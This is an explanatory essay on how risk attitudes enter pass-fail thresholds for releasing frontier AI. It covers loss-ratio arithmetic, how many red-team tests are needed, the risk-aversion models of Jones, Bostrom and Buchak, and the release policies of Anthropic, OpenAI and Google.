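# Whose Attitude to Risk Should Set the Pass-Fail Thresholds for Deploying AI

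## What a deployment gate decides and where a risk attitude enters

A deployment gate is a rule that an AI system must satisfy before its developer may release it. Someone estimates the system's risk, or measures a stand-in for it, and compares the result with a threshold. The system passes if the result is below the threshold. Otherwise, the developer holds it back, or adds safeguards and measures again. Gates matter most for frontier AI, meaning the most capable current general-purpose systems, because the possible harms include help with biological weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure and loss of human control over the systems.

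A developer who releases any system accepts some chance of such harm on behalf of everyone exposed, including people who never use it. Two people can read the same test results, agree on the odds, and still disagree about whether the chance is worth taking. Part of that disagreement comes from their risk attitudes, meaning how each ranks a gamble against a sure outcome.

### Three kinds of limit

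*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) sorts the limits now in use or under discussion by the quantity they refer to.

- A compute threshold is a limit on the amount of calculation that goes into training a system. The European Union's AI Act has one at 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). A general-purpose model above that line counts as posing systemic risk, and its provider takes on extra duties such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents.
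- A capability threshold is a limit on what the system is able to do. An example is the ability to give working instructions for acquiring a biological weapon.
- A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. It might state that a system must not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a certain amount of economic damage by more than a certain number of percentage points.

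A threshold can be set on training compute, capabilities or risk, and the quantities that are easier to measure are worse guides to harm. Developers know their training compute early and exactly, but it is a poor guide to danger, so Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a filter to pick out models for closer study. Capabilities are a better guide, and testers can measure them, but the harm also depends on how many people want to misuse the system and how well society has prepared. Risk matters most but is the hardest of the three to estimate. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier developers mostly rely on capability thresholds in practice.

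### The loss-ratio rule

The simplest model of a gate has two possible states and two possible actions. The system is either safe or unsafe, and the developer either releases it or holds it back. Write P for the probability that it is unsafe, meaning that its release would cause the harm in question. Releasing an unsafe system has a cost, C₁. Holding back a safe one also has a cost, C₂, which is the benefit that people go without. The expected cost of release is then P × C₁, and the expected cost of holding back is (1 − P) × C₂. Release is the cheaper choice when

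P × C₁ < (1 − P) × C₂.

The loss ratio, L, is C₁ divided by C₂. Dividing both sides by C₂ and rearranging gives the rule:

release if P < 1/(1 + L).

If the loss ratio L is 100, the threshold is 1/101, or about 0.99 percent; if L is 10,000, it is 1/10,001, or about 0.01 percent. A system with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsafe therefore passes at the lower ratio and fails at the higher one, on the same evidence.

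Doctors have long used this arithmetic. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) restates the classic version by Pauker and Kassirer, in which a doctor should treat a patient when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H). Here B is the net benefit of treating someone who is ill, and H is the net harm of treating someone who is not. The paper then adds a term for the patient's own values, so a patient who counts the harms of treatment as twice as bad as the illness it prevents needs twice the probability of disease before accepting treatment. *Decision curve analysis revisited*, an article on judging medical prediction models, likewise treats the ratio of losses as typically subjective, varying between clinicians and between patients. A doctor can ask the patient, but a developer releasing one system to the whole world has one threshold for a great many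 people, who would presumably give different answers.

The model leaves out that real developers can release in stages, restrict access or run more tests, and that harm comes in degrees. L also depends on how long "holding back" lasts. If five weeks is enough to find and fix the fault, delaying a safe system that long loses about a tenth of the benefit that withholding it for a year would, so L is ten times larger. A gate should therefore be stricter when failing it means a short delay than when it means a permanent ban, even if the same person with the same values sets both thresholds.

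### Four things inside one threshold

A hypothetical system would save 10 lives if it is safe and kill 1,000 people if it is not, so L, counted in lives, is 100. Whether 1/101 is the right threshold depends on four separate matters that are combined in a single published number.

Belief about the odds is the most familiar of these. It belongs in P, and better evidence should in principle bring people's estimates closer.

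No test can settle what value to place on outcomes. Someone who thinks causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one will judge causing 1,000 deaths to be more than 100 times as bad as failing to save 10 lives, and so will use a larger L.

Attitude to risk also affects the threshold. At P = 1/101, the release would on average save about 9.9 lives and cause about 9.9 deaths, so a risk-neutral person is indifferent. A risk-averse person with the same beliefs and the same valuation of each life holds the system back, because they prefer the certainty of no change to a gamble with the same average outcome. The formula gives that answer only if L is set above 100. How far above depends on a risk-aversion parameter (gamma, in the standard utility function of economics) or, in Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, on how much extra weight the person gives to worse outcomes. Minimising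 the average loss in raw lives or dollars is also a risk attitude, the neutral one.

The last factor is caution about uncertain estimates, which economists call ambiguity aversion. Suppose two equally credible expert teams put the chance of harm at 0.1 percent and 1.5 percent. The average is 0.8 percent, which passes at L = 100. Someone who dislikes not knowing which team is right may still refuse to deploy, even if they agree that 0.8 percent is the fair average.

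Sevim and Felder (2022), in *Decision Thresholds for Medical Tests Under Ambiguity Aversion*, show how to keep these apart in one formula, for a patient whose treatment may fail at either a high or a low rate. They first compute the expected utility of treatment under each rate, with a utility function whose curvature expresses risk aversion. They then put each result through a second curved function, φ, and weight the two by how credible each rate is:

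V = μ × φ(expected utility at the high rate) + (1 − μ) × φ(expected utility at the low rate).

Here μ is the believed probability that the high rate is correct. The more sharply φ curves, the more the spread between the two rates counts against treatment.

In their model, risk aversion and ambiguity aversion can make treatment either less or more attractive, depending on which action is the gamble. Both make it less attractive when the patient is certainly ill and the effect of treatment is uncertain. They make it more attractive when the doubt is over whether the patient is ill at all and treatment narrows the gap between the good and bad outcomes. Releasing an AI system usually resembles the first case. But a system that would defend hospitals against a wave of cyberattacks of unknown size might narrow the range of outcomes, and then a more risk-averse person should want a looser gate.

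### From a loss ratio to a number of tests

Developers learn about P largely through tests. In a red-team evaluation, testers act as attackers. They send prompts meant to draw harmful answers from the system and count how many succeed. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how many prompts a given loss ratio requires when none of them succeeds.

The calculation runs on odds, P/(1 − P), in place of probabilities. In that form the rule is to release if the odds of the system being unsafe are at most 1/L. A test result multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio: the probability of getting that result from an unsafe system, divided by the probability of getting it from an acceptable one. An evaluator who starts from prior odds O therefore needs a result with a likelihood ratio no greater than

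1/(L × O).

For L = 100 and even prior odds, a clean record must be a hundred times less probable from an unsafe system than from an acceptable one. Kaur therefore needs 915 clean tests if the unsafe system gives a harmful answer once in 100 prompts, 9,204 if once in 1,000, and 92,097 if once in 10,000.

These numbers are about double what a plain calculation gives. A system with harm rate p gets through n independent tests without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting that to 1/100 yields 459, 4,603 and 46,050 tests. Kaur's numbers are higher because the formula assumes that an acceptable system still gives harmful answers, at half the rate of an unsafe one. This matches the fifty percent reduction that Kaur takes to be the most common claim in safety reports. Because the acceptable system would also fail sometimes, a record without failures is weaker evidence that a system is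 acceptable rather than unsafe. If the acceptable system failed at a tenth of the unsafe rate, about 5,100 tests would be enough for an unsafe rate of 1 in 1,000, instead of 9,204.

| Harm rate of the unsafe system | Plain count, L = 100 | Kaur's count, L = 100 | Kaur's formula with L = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 459 | 915 | 1,829 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,603 | 9,204 | 18,407 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 46,050 | 92,097 | 184,193 |

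All the counts assume even prior odds and no harmful answers.

A loss ratio of 100 fits awkwardly with a comparison between one harm rate and half of it. If damage is proportional to the harm rate, the acceptable system does half as much damage as the unsafe one, and the ratio can reach 100 only if the benefits of release barely exceed the acceptable system's damage. A regulator who says that an unsafe release is a hundred times worse than a delay is probably comparing the unsafe system with a nearly harmless one, and for that regulator the plain count is the better guide. The choice of count makes little practical difference here, because the largest of the eight test suites that Kaur reviews has 2,100 prompts, which is enough at a harm rate of 1 in 100 and too few at 1 in 1,000 on either count. Dependence between prompts matters more. Test writers often produce many prompts from one template.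 With 25 prompts per template and a modest correlation of 0.1 between their results, Kaur's correction shrinks the useful sample to about 29 percent of its nominal size, which raises the number of tests needed from 915 to roughly 3,100.

You cannot tell from a test requirement alone whether the evaluator who set it was pessimistic about the system or averse to the risk, because L and the prior odds that the system is unsafe enter only as a product. An evaluator with L = 100 who thinks the system is as likely to be unsafe as safe will ask for as many tests as one with L = 1,000 who puts the odds of its being unsafe at 1 to 10.

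Raising L a hundredfold, from 100 to 10,000, only doubles the number of tests, because the count grows with the logarithm of L. Lowering the harm rate a hundredfold multiplies the count by about a hundred. The harm rate is also partly a choice, since somebody has to decide which rate is bad enough to be worth ruling out. That choice looks like a technical setting, but it may determine most of the testing rule's tolerance for risk.

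### Limits with no probability in them

Confidence levels work in the same way. By Kaur's figures, 520 clean tests put the harm rate below 0.57 percent with 95 percent confidence. At 99 percent confidence, the same tests only put it below about 0.88 percent. If the limit is 0.7 percent, the system passes at 95 percent confidence and fails at 99 percent. Using the customary 95 percent means accepting a one in twenty chance of certifying a system whose harm rate is right at the limit. Whether that chance is tolerable depends on the consequences of certifying such a system.

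A harm rate per test also differs from the risk of a deployment, in which users may try many times. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) study an AI agent that must pass several steps to complete a dangerous task. Suppose the task has four steps and the agent has failed all ten tests at each. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, we can be 97.5 percent confident that its chance of completing the task stays at or below 1 in 100 for at least 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same test results support that limit for only 10 attempts. Whoever writes the gate has to assume how many attempts there will be and how much progress a failure erases, and a more cautious author will assume more attempts and less lost progress.

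Capability thresholds reflect an attitude to risk even though they don't specify a probability. A developer who draws the line at a certain level of skill in biology accepts whatever chance of catastrophe remains just below that line. Koessler and colleagues observe that companies setting these thresholds seem to consider mostly whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, and less often how likely that is. The company then doesn't know what chance it has accepted. That chance may also differ between dangers, with a strict line for cyberattacks and a lax one for biological weapons, even though nobody decided to care less about biological weapons.

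Finally, a safety margin is purely a way of being cautious about estimates. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for a margin to cover factors such as tests that miss some of a model's abilities, later improvements in those abilities, and safeguards that users get around. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often omit it. Setting no margin is also a choice about how to treat uncertainty, and a bold one given how rough the estimates for AI are.

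### The case for writing the number down

If every gate contains an attitude to risk anyway, there is a case for stating it as a risk threshold. Koessler and colleagues argue that a limit in common units, such as expected deaths or dollars of damage, lets a company treat different dangers consistently. It also links risk estimates to decisions, so that nobody can produce an estimate and then ignore it, and leaves developers free to find better safeguards. Finally, it fixes what counts as acceptable before the company has a finished product and a strong wish to sell it.

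That last argument has support from people who build the testing tools. *agent-risk* (2026), a framework for assessing changes to AI agents, warns that a deployer could pick a loss or a margin that favours approval, and recommends declaring the decision rule before reading the results. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, go further and split certification into two stages. A public authority first sets the acceptable probability of failure, openly treating this as a normative choice, and engineers then test whether the system meets it. They find no major AI framework that now states acceptable risk in numbers.

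The main objection to risk thresholds is that the risk estimates are unreliable. There have been few incidents to learn from, the worst outcomes are rare, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their systems can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence about possible attackers. General-purpose systems also have so many downstream effects that someone must first decide which ones count. And a strict limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates, so motivated reasoning shifts from setting the threshold to estimating the risk. Koessler and colleagues add that the value judgements are very hard, but this seems the weakest objection, since companies already make those judgements, without stating them, each time they release a system. The poor quality of the estimates is a much better reason for hesitation, because a limit of 1 in 10,000 is little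 help in deciding whether to release a system if competent estimates differ by a factor of a hundred. Koessler and colleagues conclude that, for now, risk thresholds should help to set capability thresholds and should inform release decisions without determining them.

Anyone who does set a risk threshold has, in their view, three trade-offs to settle. The first is how to weigh harms against benefits. Maritime regulators did this by adopting aviation's ratio of benefit to deaths, with company revenue as the measure of benefit, a method that would miss much of the value of, say, a scientific discovery made with AI. The second is how far the cost of reducing a risk should count as a reason for tolerating it. The third is how to act under uncertainty, which they frame as balancing false negatives (dangerous systems that pass) against false positives (safe systems that fail). All three affect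 L in the loss-ratio rule. Larger benefits and more expensive safeguards lower L because they make holding back a safe system worse, while greater concern about false negatives raises L.

They illustrate the trade-off over uncertainty with a rule from the Dutch nuclear industry, which limits the yearly probability of an accident killing 10 × N people to 1 in 100,000 divided by N². The limit is 1 in 100,000 for an accident with 10 deaths, 1 in 10 million for one with 100 deaths, and 1 in a billion for one with 1,000 deaths. Each tenfold rise in deaths makes the limit a hundred times stricter, whereas a regulator concerned only with the average number of deaths would make it ten times stricter. The extra factor of ten could reflect risk aversion or a judgement that one accident with 1,000 deaths damages a society more than a hundred accidents with 10 deaths each, and the formula would be the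 same in both cases.

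## How far the risk-aversion parameter moves the threshold

Economists usually describe an attitude to risk by the shape of a utility function, which assigns a value to each amount of something good, most often a year's consumption. If each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, the function curves, and someone who maximises expected utility will refuse a fair bet because losing would lower their utility more than winning would raise it. The more the function curves, the more risk-averse the person is.

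The standard formula has constant relative risk aversion (CRRA), which means that a person feels the same about staking a tenth of their consumption whether they are rich or poor:

u(c) = ū + c^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ), or u(c) = ū + log c when γ = 1.

Here c is consumption and γ (gamma) is the risk-aversion parameter. The constant ū sets how good it is to be alive compared with being dead, which has a utility of 0.

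Suppose your consumption next year will be either $20,000 or $80,000, with equal chances. A risk-neutral person (γ = 0) thinks this is as good as a certain $50,000. The gamble is worth a certain $40,000 at γ = 1, $32,000 at γ = 2, and about $27,400 at γ = 3.

These modest differences become enormous when the payoff is a transformed economy. At γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same utility, while at γ = 2 each doubling adds half as much as the last, so utility never exceeds ū however rich people become. Utility has a ceiling like this whenever γ is above 1, but not when it is 1 or below. The evidence doesn't settle whether to use a value above 1. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a study of growth and extinction risk from AI, uses values from 0.7 to 2 in its model to cover the reasonable estimates in the empirical literature.

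### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Charles Jones uses the CRRA formula to ask how much risk of human extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth. While the society runs an advanced AI, consumption per person grows at a rate g, and each year of use has a probability δ of killing everyone. After T years, consumption has risen by a factor of e^(gT), and the chance of survival is e^(−δT). To keep the mathematics simple, Jones assumes that the society chooses T once, takes the whole gamble immediately and, if it survives, keeps the higher consumption for ever.

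One more year of use raises consumption by g in all later years. It also adds a probability δ of losing those years altogether. To compare the two, Jones needs the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption:

v(c) = u(c)/(u′(c) × c),

where u′(c) is the utility of one more dollar. Another year of use is worth it as long as δ × v(c) is less than g. The size of the population and the discount rate multiply both sides equally, so they cancel. The society should stop when

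v(c) = g/δ.

For the United States, Jones uses a typical value of $10 million for the remaining 40 years of a 40-year-old's life, or $250,000 a year. Consumption is about $40,000 per person, so a year of life is worth roughly six years' consumption. If the AI brings 10 percent growth and a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction, the ratio of growth to risk, g/δ, is 10. Society should then keep running the AI until people are rich enough that a year of life is worth ten years' consumption.

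How rich the society must be before it stops depends on γ. At γ = 1, the value of life rises only with the logarithm of consumption, so consumption has to grow 55-fold. That takes 40 years, with a total extinction risk of 33 percent. At γ = 2, the value of life rises much faster, so a 57 percent gain in consumption is enough. The society stops after four and a half years, having accepted a 4 percent risk. At γ = 3, it stops after about two and a half years, with a 2 percent risk.

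Jones then doubles the yearly risk to 2 percent. This lowers g/δ to 5, which is below six, so the society should never switch the AI on, whatever its γ. The break-even yearly risk is the 10 percent growth rate divided by six, or about 1.7 percent. It is the same for every γ because Jones sets ū separately for each one, so that a year of life today is always worth six years' consumption. In this model, γ affects how long the society should run the AI but not whether it should start.

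The table gives the total risk of extinction that the society accepts. The columns for 1 and 2 percent are Jones's, and the other two apply the same formula to other yearly risks.

| γ | Yearly risk 0.5% | Yearly risk 1% | Yearly risk 1.5% | Yearly risk 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 33% | 10% | never starts |
| 2 | 5% | 4% | 1.4% | never starts |
| 3 | 3% | 2% | 0.7% | never starts |

Beliefs about the yearly risk can matter as much as attitudes to risk. At a yearly risk of 1 percent, raising γ from 1 to 3 cuts the accepted risk to about a fourteenth, but doubling the yearly risk cuts it to zero. Jones describes both yearly figures as "completely made up", and experts on AI risk disagree by much more than a factor of two. A regulator who knew the public's γ exactly still wouldn't know whether to allow the system at all without knowing whether the yearly risk was 1 or 2 percent.

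The total accepted risk in the table also rises as the yearly risk falls, which is slightly odd. A safer AI offers a better trade-off each year, so the society uses it for more years.

Wealth also affects the threshold. Jones points out that poor people should be more willing to gamble than rich people, because extra consumption is worth more to them. With γ = 2, someone on half the average American consumption values a year of life at 2.5 years of their own consumption, and would start if the yearly risk were below 4 percent. Someone on twice the average values it at 13 years, and would start only if the risk were below about 0.8 percent. Their thresholds differ by a factor of five even though they have the same risk-aversion parameter and the same beliefs.

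### A single risk at release, and the exception for longer lives

Jones's second model is closer to a deployment gate. Adopting the AI carries a single, immediate risk of extinction, and society should adopt if that risk is below a cut-off. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year, which corresponds to a life expectancy of 100 years. The future counts for less at an effective rate of 1 percent a year. These are the highest risks worth accepting:

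| γ | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite consumption at once | AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In the first scenario, raising the risk-aversion parameter γ from roughly 1 to 3 moves the threshold about as far as raising the loss ratio from about 2 to about 52.

The cut-off for infinite consumption is low at γ = 2 because utility has a ceiling. With today's consumption set to 1, today's utility is 6 and the ceiling is 7, so infinite consumption can add only a seventh of the ceiling. Ordinary growth would provide half of that anyway, once the future is discounted, which leaves a cut-off of half of a seventh, or 7.1 percent. At γ of 1 or below, utility has no ceiling, and in the model any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking for infinite consumption.

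Jones finds that result unappealing and notes that economists mostly work with γ above 1. This reaction seems sensible, but it means judging γ partly by the threshold it produces, and γ then can't serve as independent support for that threshold.

When γ is 2 or more, the cut-offs are generally low, except in the last column. If AI also halves the death rate, so that people live 200 years on average, the cut-off at γ = 2 rises from 4.9 to 29 percent. Extra years of life aren't subject to the ceiling on the value of consumption, and Jones describes them as "in the same units" as the risk of extinction.

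If we ignore growth, a life is worth 1/0.02 = 50 discounted years with 1 percent mortality and 1 percent discounting. With 0.5 percent mortality, it is worth 1/0.015, or about 67. A 25 percent chance of death exactly cancels that gain. Society should therefore accept a risk of about 25 percent at any γ, before counting any economic benefit, which is why the last column hardly changes between γ = 2 and γ = 3. The threshold depends far more on the factual question of whether AI will produce medicine that halves mortality than on which of those two values γ takes.

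Caring more about the distant future can raise or lower the cut-off. In the infinite-consumption scenario with γ = 2, Jones lowers the discount rate far enough that future people count for much more. Without longer lives, the cut-off falls from 7 to 3 percent, because the future that could be lost counts for more. With longer lives, it rises from 30 to 91 percent. The 91 percent figure depends heavily on the assumption that birth rates stay the same, so that fewer deaths make the population grow permanently faster. In an alternative example with a fixed number of births and no discounting, doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a risk of up to 50 percent.

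These models leave out the possibility of making the AI safer first. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, considers this option and calculates that avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than annual GDP per capita. In most of the paper's scenarios, spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified even if future generations are given no weight. If that is right, spending money to reduce the risk will often be better than accepting it, even when the risk is below the cut-off.

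A deeper problem is that the CRRA formula uses γ to describe both how people feel about gambles and how willing they are to move consumption from one year to another. *The Economics of p(doom)* warns that using it here assumes the second kind of behaviour also governs humanity's willingness to accept extinction, and calls this "uncharted territory". Saving steadily for retirement reveals something about how a person values money at different ages, but it is weak evidence of how they feel about everyone dying.

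### Risk aversion over years of life

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes longer lives the centre of the calculation. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers AI far more capable than humans and asks when launching it would be best for people who are alive now. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful launch would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it increases life expectancy when

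(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below 97 percent. If success only raised the remaining 40 years to 60, the cut-off would be 33 percent.

The 97 percent figure applies to someone who is risk-neutral about years of life and so values 1,400 years 35 times as much as 40. Bostrom doubts that many people are like this, since few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying on the spot. He therefore applies the CRRA formula, with γ = 0.26, to life-years that are adjusted for quality and discounted over time. This value of γ comes from health economics, where researchers have fit a power function, t^α, to people's preferences about length of life and typically find α between 0.65 and 0.85. Since γ = 1 − α, this puts γ between 0.15 and 0.35.

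A γ of 0.26 is mild risk aversion. Someone with this value would accept up to a 40 percent chance of immediate death in exchange for doubling their remaining life, compared with 50 percent for a risk-neutral person. In Bostrom's simple launch-or-never comparison, without discounting, it lowers the cut-off from 97 to about 93 percent. Discounting future years by 3 percent a year, with no risk aversion, has a much larger effect, lowering the cut-off to about 44 percent.

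Bostrom's fuller model allows for waiting. Safety research reduces the risk each year, while people go on dying of ordinary causes. In one case, the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, life after a successful launch is twice as good as life now, and the discount rate is 3 percent. A risk-neutral planner then waits 6.7 years and launches when the risk has fallen to about 25 percent. A risk-averse planner with γ = 0.26 waits 8.4 years and launches at about 21 percent. If the risk starts at 20 percent instead, the risk-neutral planner launches immediately and the risk-averse one waits 1.1 years. When safety research cuts the risk by 90 percent a year, the two waits differ by only about a month, because neither planner needs to wait long.

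In another version of the model, research speeds up once the finished system exists and people can study it directly. Bostrom therefore suggests developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly, often for months or a few years, before full deployment. So his paper supports a gate just before release, even though it tolerates very large risks.

People would disagree about when to launch. Bostrom expects an earlier launch to suit people who are old, ill, poor or unhappy, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. He also expects it to suit people who are less risk-averse about life-years and, if life after launch would be much better than life now, people who discount the future more. People who are healthy and comfortable should prefer to wait.

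The acceptable risk can differ widely even between people with the same attitude to risk. In the launch-or-never comparison, a risk-neutral person who discounts at 3 percent and expects no change in quality of life should accept a risk of up to about 76 percent with 10 years left to live, but only about 34 percent with 60 years left. Bostrom adds that giving priority to the worst-off would favour an earlier launch. An old person might still prefer a somewhat later launch for a grandchild's sake, and a young person might prefer an earlier one for a parent's sake, but he thinks these concerns may roughly cancel out.

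### Why the two gammas cannot be swapped

Jones's γ of 2 describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value, while Bostrom's γ of 0.26 describes how quickly extra years of life do. Because these are different goods, the two values need not reflect the views of a cautious person and a bold one. One person can consistently hold both if they think a second million dollars would add little to their life but a second century would add nearly as much as the first.

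Swapping the two values of γ gives absurd results. With γ = 2 over life-years, dying immediately has a utility of minus infinity, so nobody should accept any added chance of death for any number of extra years. With γ = 0.26 in Jones's first model, the value of a year of life, measured in consumption, falls as people get richer. It never reaches ten years' consumption, so the society never switches the AI off, and extinction becomes practically certain.

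A survey about gambles with money therefore can't supply the risk-aversion parameter for a rule about deaths. Many real systems would affect both wealth and survival, and whoever sets the threshold for such a system needs a utility function that specifies how the two trade off.

### Objections to Bostrom's framing

Bostrom notes that the probability of extinction in his model could also stand for the expected fraction of people killed. The launch-or-never comparison that justifies a 97 percent chance of everyone dying therefore also justifies the certain death of 97 percent of people, if the survivors live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the second bargain monstrous, yet extinction is arguably worse, because the survivors of a partial catastrophe could have descendants.

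Jones's models have the same feature. He acknowledges that many people instinctively want to treat the two cases differently, which could lead to stricter cut-offs. Neither value of γ can capture that instinct, because each describes how one person's consumption or lifespan adds up, while the instinct is about everyone dying together.

Bostrom has replied to critics that 97 percent is the point where life expectancy breaks even under the model's assumptions, and that calling it "acceptable" would be misleading. He has also suggested that killing people by lottery may differ morally from letting a technology go ahead, even if the expected outcomes are identical. The first reply is right about the simplest model, but it is a weaker defense of the later models, in which launching is still the recommended choice in some cases at risks of around 20 percent.

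In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström makes the best-known complaint, that the analysis ignores future generations, which were central to Bostrom's earlier work. Bostrom acknowledges this limit, leaves the wider perspective for later work and says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Häggström regards the disclaimer as a way of avoiding responsibility for a reckless conclusion.

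Bostrom has since said that he would defend the narrow perspective only as a possible part of a more plausible view, not as the correct view overall. He also said that governments already give far more weight to living citizens than to people in the distant future. That is a fair defence of the exercise as philosophy, but the exercise is a weak basis for a release threshold, because a threshold has to reflect everything that matters. Governments and voters may care less about future people than about living ones and still care whether there are any.

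Häggström also argues that the model misdescribes living people. He expects most people would reject even a 1 percent chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000. Bostrom anticipates part of this objection, noting that what people say they want can reflect different beliefs about the risk, concern for others or a misunderstanding of their own interests. Häggström considers it paternalism to override their answers on those grounds, and he rejects such paternalism when everyone's lives are at stake. The main question here is whether the threshold should follow what people want or what someone calculates would be good for them.

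Häggström's last objection is that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström would require a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom compares launching it to risky surgery for a fatal illness. He has answered a similar criticism by saying that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that a doctor can still set out the trade-offs beforehand. If so, the calculation is advice to the people who would bear the risk, and they remain free to refuse the launch.

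A more practical objection is that superintelligence may not be the only route to longer lives, which Bostrom treats as a variation on the main model. In one scenario with a starting risk of 50 percent, the best pause before deployment is 1.3 years. If other medicine had already brought death rates down to the same very low level as superintelligence would, the best pause would be 6.3 years, or 14.9 years with a discount rate of 1.5 percent instead of 3 percent. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* doesn't estimate how likely such medicine is, and for a 30-year-old that probability may be one of the most important numbers in the calculation.

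### Giving extra weight to bad outcomes

In all of these models, caution comes from the curvature of the utility function, and so from how good the outcomes are. Someone might accept every utility and probability in the model and still think a gamble is worth less than its average utility. Expected utility theory doesn't allow this, but Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility does. It adds a function, r, that converts the probability of doing better into the weight a person gives that improvement.

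Suppose a catastrophe has a utility of 0, a successful release 1 and the status quo 0.9. These utilities already account for any diminishing value of extra wealth or extra years. If the release causes a catastrophe with probability P, its expected utility is 1 − P, which is higher than the status quo's 0.9 when P is below 10 percent. The loss-ratio rule gives the same threshold, because a catastrophe loses 0.9 and holding back a safe system loses 0.1.

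Now suppose that r(p) = p², so the person squares the probability of success. A 90 percent chance of success then gets a weight of only 0.81, and the release is worse than the status quo. The person releases if

(1 − P)² > 0.9,

which requires P to be below about 5.1 percent. The squared weighting has roughly halved the threshold without changing any belief about the odds or any judgement about how good the outcomes are.

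With more than two outcomes, the calculation starts from the worst one, which the person is sure to get at least. It then adds each step up to a better outcome, multiplied by r of the probability of doing at least that well. Imagine a release with a 4 percent chance of catastrophe (0), a 60 percent chance of modest success (0.95) and a 36 percent chance of full success (1). Its expected utility is 0.93, so an expected-utility maximiser releases it. The risk-weighted value with r(p) = p² is

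0.95 × 0.96² + 0.05 × 0.36² ≈ 0.88,

which is below 0.9, so this person holds it back. The chance of catastrophe is under 5.1 percent, but the release fails anyway because the benefits are probably modest. A gate that looked only at the probability of catastrophe would miss this.

The same adjustment can be added to Jones's second model. For an AI that brings 10 percent growth, squaring the probability of survival lowers the cut-offs from 35, 4.9 and 1.9 percent to about 19, 2.5 and 1 percent. A person can therefore be cautious both because great wealth adds little to life and because they give extra weight to the worst case.

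The theory doesn't require squaring. When the threshold is already low, how much r lowers it further depends on how steeply r rises just before certainty. Raising the probability of success to the power k divides a small threshold by about k, so cubing it in the example with a status quo of 0.9 gives a threshold of 3.5 percent. Lowering the threshold from 10 percent to 0.1 percent would take a power of about 105, and someone who weighted all probabilities that way would treat a 90 percent chance of success as practically worthless. A function that is steep only near certainty avoids that problem. Unless their r has that shape, a person who wants a limit as strict as 1 in 1,000 probably thinks that the catastrophe is much worse, compared with the benefits, than these utilities imply.

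## Who sets the thresholds for AI now

Each of these calculations needs someone to choose a value for γ, for a loss ratio or for a limit on the probability of harm. For the most capable AI systems, that person is usually an executive at the company that built the system. The release policies of the three leading American developers don't give a value for any of these numbers.

The present version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's own approach to severe risks, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains to regulators how the company meets its legal duties. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers the models Google DeepMind builds.

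All three companies decide whether to deploy a model in two stages. Testers first check whether the model has reached a capability threshold, such as being able to help a novice make a known biological weapon. The company can still deploy a model that has reached one if it is satisfied with the risk that remains after safeguards. So capability thresholds mostly determine which models need safeguards and closer study, and the pass-fail decision is a judgement about the remaining risk.

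| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for release | Whether the benefits justify the remaining risk | Whether the remaining risk is "acceptable" | Whether the remaining risk is "acceptable" |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate, on staff advice | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" |
| Highest acceptable probability of harm | None stated | None stated | None stated |
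| Baseline for help with weapons | The best AI models of 2023, for novel weapons | Tools available in 2021 | A world without generative AI |
| Effect of careless rivals | Can help to justify release, if the board and a trust approve | Can lower the safeguards required, on conditions | Can lower the estimate of added risk |

### What counts as acceptable

Anthropic's policy used to be closer to a fixed threshold. In the first version, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research centre GovAI. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. It now lists the safeguards it plans to have whatever other companies do, and separately lists what it thinks the whole industry should do, such as making a strong argument that small groups of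 users "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm". Anthropic doesn't promise to meet the second list on its own.

Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report. Its staff assess each danger, describe the risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether they think the benefits justify it. This weighing of risks and benefits is the loss-ratio rule's comparison of C₁ with C₂, done without figures. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether the plans go ahead. After deciding, they normally inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board.

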